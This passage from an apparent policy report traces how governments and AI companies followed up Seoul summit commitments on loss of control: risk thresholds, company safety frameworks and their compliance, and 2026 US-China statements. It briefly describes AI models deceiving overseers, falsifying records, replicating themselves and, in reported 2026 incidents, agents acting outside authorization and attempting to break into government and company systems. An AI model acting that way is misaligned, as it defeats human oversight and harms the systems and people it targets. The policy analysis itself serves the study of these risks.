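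Participants noticed that developers often set thresholds for the same three dangers, namely weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and models that act autonomously. Some warned against applying one standard to all three, since cybercrime is an established problem and the risks from autonomy are "more novel". The session ended with basic questions still open, including what to do when a model crosses a threshold, although ministers had hoped to have proposals ready by then. The two organisations wrote that the discussions had "started this urgent process".

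Before the summit, the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, published *AI risk thresholds*, a set of recommendations that relied on the ministers' wording in Seoul. CFG asked governments to adopt interim thresholds based on whether a model could help make biological agents, replicate itself, or alter and improve its own code. It argued that imperfect limits were better than none, and that regulators of radiation and food safety had also relied on expert judgement where experiments were lacking. It also wanted governments to agree on definitions of "alignment", "deception" and "control", which no summit text defines.

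Governments did set thresholds based on the amount of computation used to train a model. According to CFG, the EU's AI Act uses a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> calculations, and President Biden's executive order used 10<sup>26</sup>. Training computation is easy to check and identifies the largest models, but it does not measure how a model behaves. A smaller model may be better at deceiving its overseers than a very large one. There is no sign that any government published a threshold for evasion of oversight before Paris or since.

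The leaked draft of the Paris Statement did not develop the thresholds further. Herbie Bradley, a former AISI employee, told Transformer that the draft contained nothing concrete on "government testing of AI systems".

### What the companies promised

The companies' promise is more demanding than the ministers'. In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the UK and South Korea announced on 21 May 2024, sixteen organisations promised to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" before the Paris summit. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu. By February 2025, the Chinese companies 01.AI and MiniMax and the American companies Magic and Nvidia had joined, bringing the total to twenty.

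Each company's framework was supposed to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless the company reduced them. The company would explain how it had chosen the thresholds, give examples of situations that would cross them, and monitor how close its models were to crossing them. It would get advice from "trusted actors", including its own government "as appropriate". If it could not keep a risk below its threshold, it would not "develop or deploy a model or system at all". No government accepted anything so restrictive in a summit declaration.

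But the companies would choose their own thresholds, and those thresholds did not have to cover loss of control. The commitments name no specific danger. They require companies to consider "foreseeable use and misuse", which does not obviously include a model that works against its developer. A framework that covered only biological weapons could therefore satisfy the text.

The companies also made their promise the day before ministers agreed paragraph 1.4, on systems that evade human oversight, so they were not responding to a published declaration's call to deal with evasion. Ideas may still have passed between the two texts, because the British and South Korean governments were involved in both.

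### How many companies kept the promise

Most of the new frameworks appeared around the deadline, as the following counts show.

| Date of count | Companies with a framework | Counted by |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 4 | *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* |
| Soon after the Paris summit | 11 | METR |
| March 2025 | 12 | METR |
| November 2025 | At least 12 | *International AI Safety Report 2025* |

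*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) included four companies, among them OpenAI, which had published its framework before the Seoul summit. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list compiled soon after the Paris summit, added seven more, and a March review by METR (2025) added Nvidia. According to the second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), more than half of the twelve companies announced their frameworks in 2025. Since all twelve were on METR's list by March, those announcements must have come within about three months.

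Progress among the signatories then stopped. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reported in November that eight of the twenty had still not kept their promise, including all three Chinese companies. Judging by METR's list, the other five were IBM, Samsung, Inflection AI, Mistral AI and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. METR gave IBM some credit for summarising its existing practices, and Samsung some credit for publishing a framework for AI on its own devices.

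The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog that monitors AI companies, graded the original sixteen signatories nine days after the deadline and found that ten had left at least part of the promise unfulfilled. By METR's count, ten of the sixteen had published a framework, so some companies, including Meta and xAI, had published one that fell short. No company received a grade above B-, and six received an F.

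A more detailed review, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), reached a similar conclusion. The researchers scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria taken partly from the practices of industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores were low, which they thought might be natural in such a new field. More seriously, they found that many promises were too vague for anyone to predict what a company would do or to determine whether it had kept its word. Such vagueness defeats the purpose of a threshold. The companies had agreed in Seoul that outsiders should be able to tell, writing in the commitments that "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached".

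By July 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller versions of their frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and the EU, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). The institute still judged that the frameworks had "weak teeth", because they sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits and a clear statement of who makes the decisions. The institute campaigns for stricter rules, but Stelling and colleagues had found much the same weaknesses by a different method.

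### Whether the frameworks cover loss of control

Most of the frameworks deal with something close to loss of control. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, most cover "advanced autonomous behaviour" as well as weapons and cyberattacks. The Midas Project found that many companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, addressed "deceptive alignment", in which a model appears to share its developers' aims while pursuing others.

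An exact count would depend on whether to include frameworks that cover only autonomy. An agent that runs a warehouse for a month without help is highly autonomous, but the manager can still read its records and turn it off. Another agent might need help with every delivery and still falsify the records. The ministers in Seoul were worried about this kind of deception, which a framework might miss if it measures only how long a model can work alone.

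Some companies have since come closer to the ministers' description in paragraph 1.4. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that several developers updated their frameworks in 2025 with sections on harmful manipulation, misalignment, and autonomous replication and adaptation, all of which that paragraph covers. Governments left these subjects out of the Paris Statement in February 2025, so companies evidently did not need a current declaration to keep working on them.

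The Seoul wording may still have helped, but the companies could equally have taken these terms from the 2023 research that the ministers probably drew on.

### Mandate or symbol

One explanation for this record is that a declaration gives officials a mandate and a deadline. A civil servant who wants to spend six months on thresholds can cite a sentence that ministers signed, and a minister who faces another summit has a reason to ask for results. If governments drop the sentence, the work becomes harder to defend. Another explanation is that the words were mostly symbolic, and the institutes, companies and lawmakers who cared about loss of control carried on without them.

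Events before Paris give the mandate view some support. AISI and the OECD cited the ministers' plan when they held their session, and CFG used it to argue for common limits. The companies' rush to publish in early 2025 is better evidence, because it shows that a voluntary deadline can change what organisations do.

But that evidence concerns deadlines, and the companies' text contained no control language. Under that text, named companies were to publish a document by a certain date, so METR and The Midas Project could list which ones had done it. W3 had almost the same deadline and was in the statement with the most specific control language of any summit, yet governments did not produce the thresholds. The plan did not make anyone responsible for writing them or require a specific document, and the wording about evasion did not make up for that.

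The timing also weakens the claim that dropping the words ended the follow-up. Governments had already missed their target before the Paris Statement came out, when their Seoul wording was still the latest agreed at any summit. The Paris text may have made it easier to abandon the thresholds afterwards, because nobody had to explain the failure or set another date. Companies benefited too, because without the "clear monitoring" promised in an early draft, no government had to report that nine of the twenty signatories had no full framework.

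Something similar happened to another voluntary pledge, which AI companies made at the Munich Security Conference in 2024 to help protect elections from misuse of their technology. Kraus notes that the pledge expired at the end of that year and that the 2025 conference made no effort to replace it. Elections and the misuse of AI both continued. The pledge may have lapsed only because its sponsors had lost interest, in which case new wording would not have revived the work.

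Plenty of evidence also supports the symbolic view. Kraus lists much that continued after Paris, including joint testing by several national institutes, an agreement between the British and Canadian institutes, a first dialogue on AI between the UK and China, and work on voluntary technical standards. In a RUSI commentary, Campos and Touzet saw promising rules for managing risk in early drafts of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. According to Stelling and colleagues, new legislation increasingly uses the company frameworks to hold companies to account and includes them in reporting requirements. Frameworks that began as voluntary promises can therefore stay in use after the summit that produced them.

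Kraus draws the opposite conclusion from his list, calling such efforts "increasingly the exception rather than the norm". He also shows that the change went well beyond the AI summits. In 2023, the G7 wrote a code of conduct for AI developers that mentioned testing models for the ability to replicate themselves, but its leaders' 2025 statement on AI did not contain the word "safety". Because governments retreated in several forums at once, the change in the Paris wording probably reflected their declining interest more than it caused it.

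A national institute can test a model and a company can rewrite its framework on its own, but common thresholds need governments to agree, and no visible effort has continued that work. The view that the change in wording was symbolic is right about research and company policy, but it does not account for the part of the Seoul plan that governments could only complete together.

The control wording mattered less than both its supporters and opponents assumed. It gave people who already wanted to work on the problem something to cite. To get anyone else to do the work, ministers would have had to say who would write the thresholds and then ask for them the next year. By contrast, the New Delhi company commitments, which don't concern loss of control, specify a product and a date.

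### Government texts after the incidents of 2026

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that in mid-2026, AI agents from leading developers acted outside their authorization and tried to break into government websites and other companies' systems. Governments could no longer dismiss loss of control as science fiction, so one might have expected them to bring the term back into official texts.

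The White House had an early opportunity to use the loss-of-control language after President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September. It announced a regular dialogue with China "to exchange views on risks and benefits" of what it calls super intelligence, and a channel between the two countries for reporting incidents. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes the main sentence of the fact sheet, which does not mention human control, oversight or misalignment.

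The dialogue's name is misleading on this point. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" to mean AI far more capable than people, which many of them associate with loss of control. The White House uses it simply as President Trump's preferred term for AI, so a dialogue on "super intelligence" could be about chatbots.

The incident channel is more practical than most of what the summits produced, and it shows that governments can respond to a problem without naming it in a declaration. But the fact sheet does not define an incident, and Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that it is unclear what each side would have to tell the other. If an American company's agent copied itself to a server in Shanghai and did nothing harmful there, the US government might regard this as an embarrassing fault at a private company, while the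 Chinese government might regard it as an attack. Before the summit, the United States had proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security, which would not settle whether this case counts. The Seoul ministers' list of behaviours would settle it, because the list includes replication without human approval.

On 29 September, four days after the White House released the fact sheet, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord. All six companies had also signed the Seoul commitments. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). "Internal controls" are a company's procedures for checking its own conduct. They could include checks on whether people can stop a model, but the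 term is common in accounting and is not in itself control language. An external auditor would at least address one of the weaknesses that the Future of Life Institute had found in the companies' frameworks.

American officials, meanwhile, used "control" to mean government control of AI developers, which they opposed, whereas the Bletchley signatories had been concerned with people's control of AI systems. Kratsios, who had led the American delegation in New Delhi, said that the United States rejected "a globalist scheme of control" for the technology, as Stan reports. Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in November that he opposed "anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. This usage may be one reason American texts avoid the word, although Trump also said of the technology that "we have to watch it".

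Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent came closer to the old language on 10 November. According to a Reuters report in Business Standard, *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026), he expected the US and China to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". The quoted phrase concerns human oversight, and the testing resembles what ministers had planned in Seoul. But this was one minister's speech, given before the meeting at which the two presidents were to discuss the dialogue.

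Xi was more direct when he met Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), he said the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control". His plain wording is notable because China had not joined the Seoul statement, but it comes from China's account of the conversation, and Trump did not endorse it.

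Trump and Xi did agree on something narrower. Bessent said the next day that they wanted people to take part in any military decision involving AI, and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This goes further than the agreement Kraus mentions between Xi and President Biden on limiting AI in nuclear decisions. It also addresses the gradual loss of control that the Seoul ministers had left out. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless governments specify which decisions people must make.

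However, the understanding covers only armed forces and would not apply to the civilian agents involved in the 2026 incidents. VOA reports that it does not appear in any written statement released after the talks, so an official who wants to hold either government to it will have to rely on Bessent's television interview.
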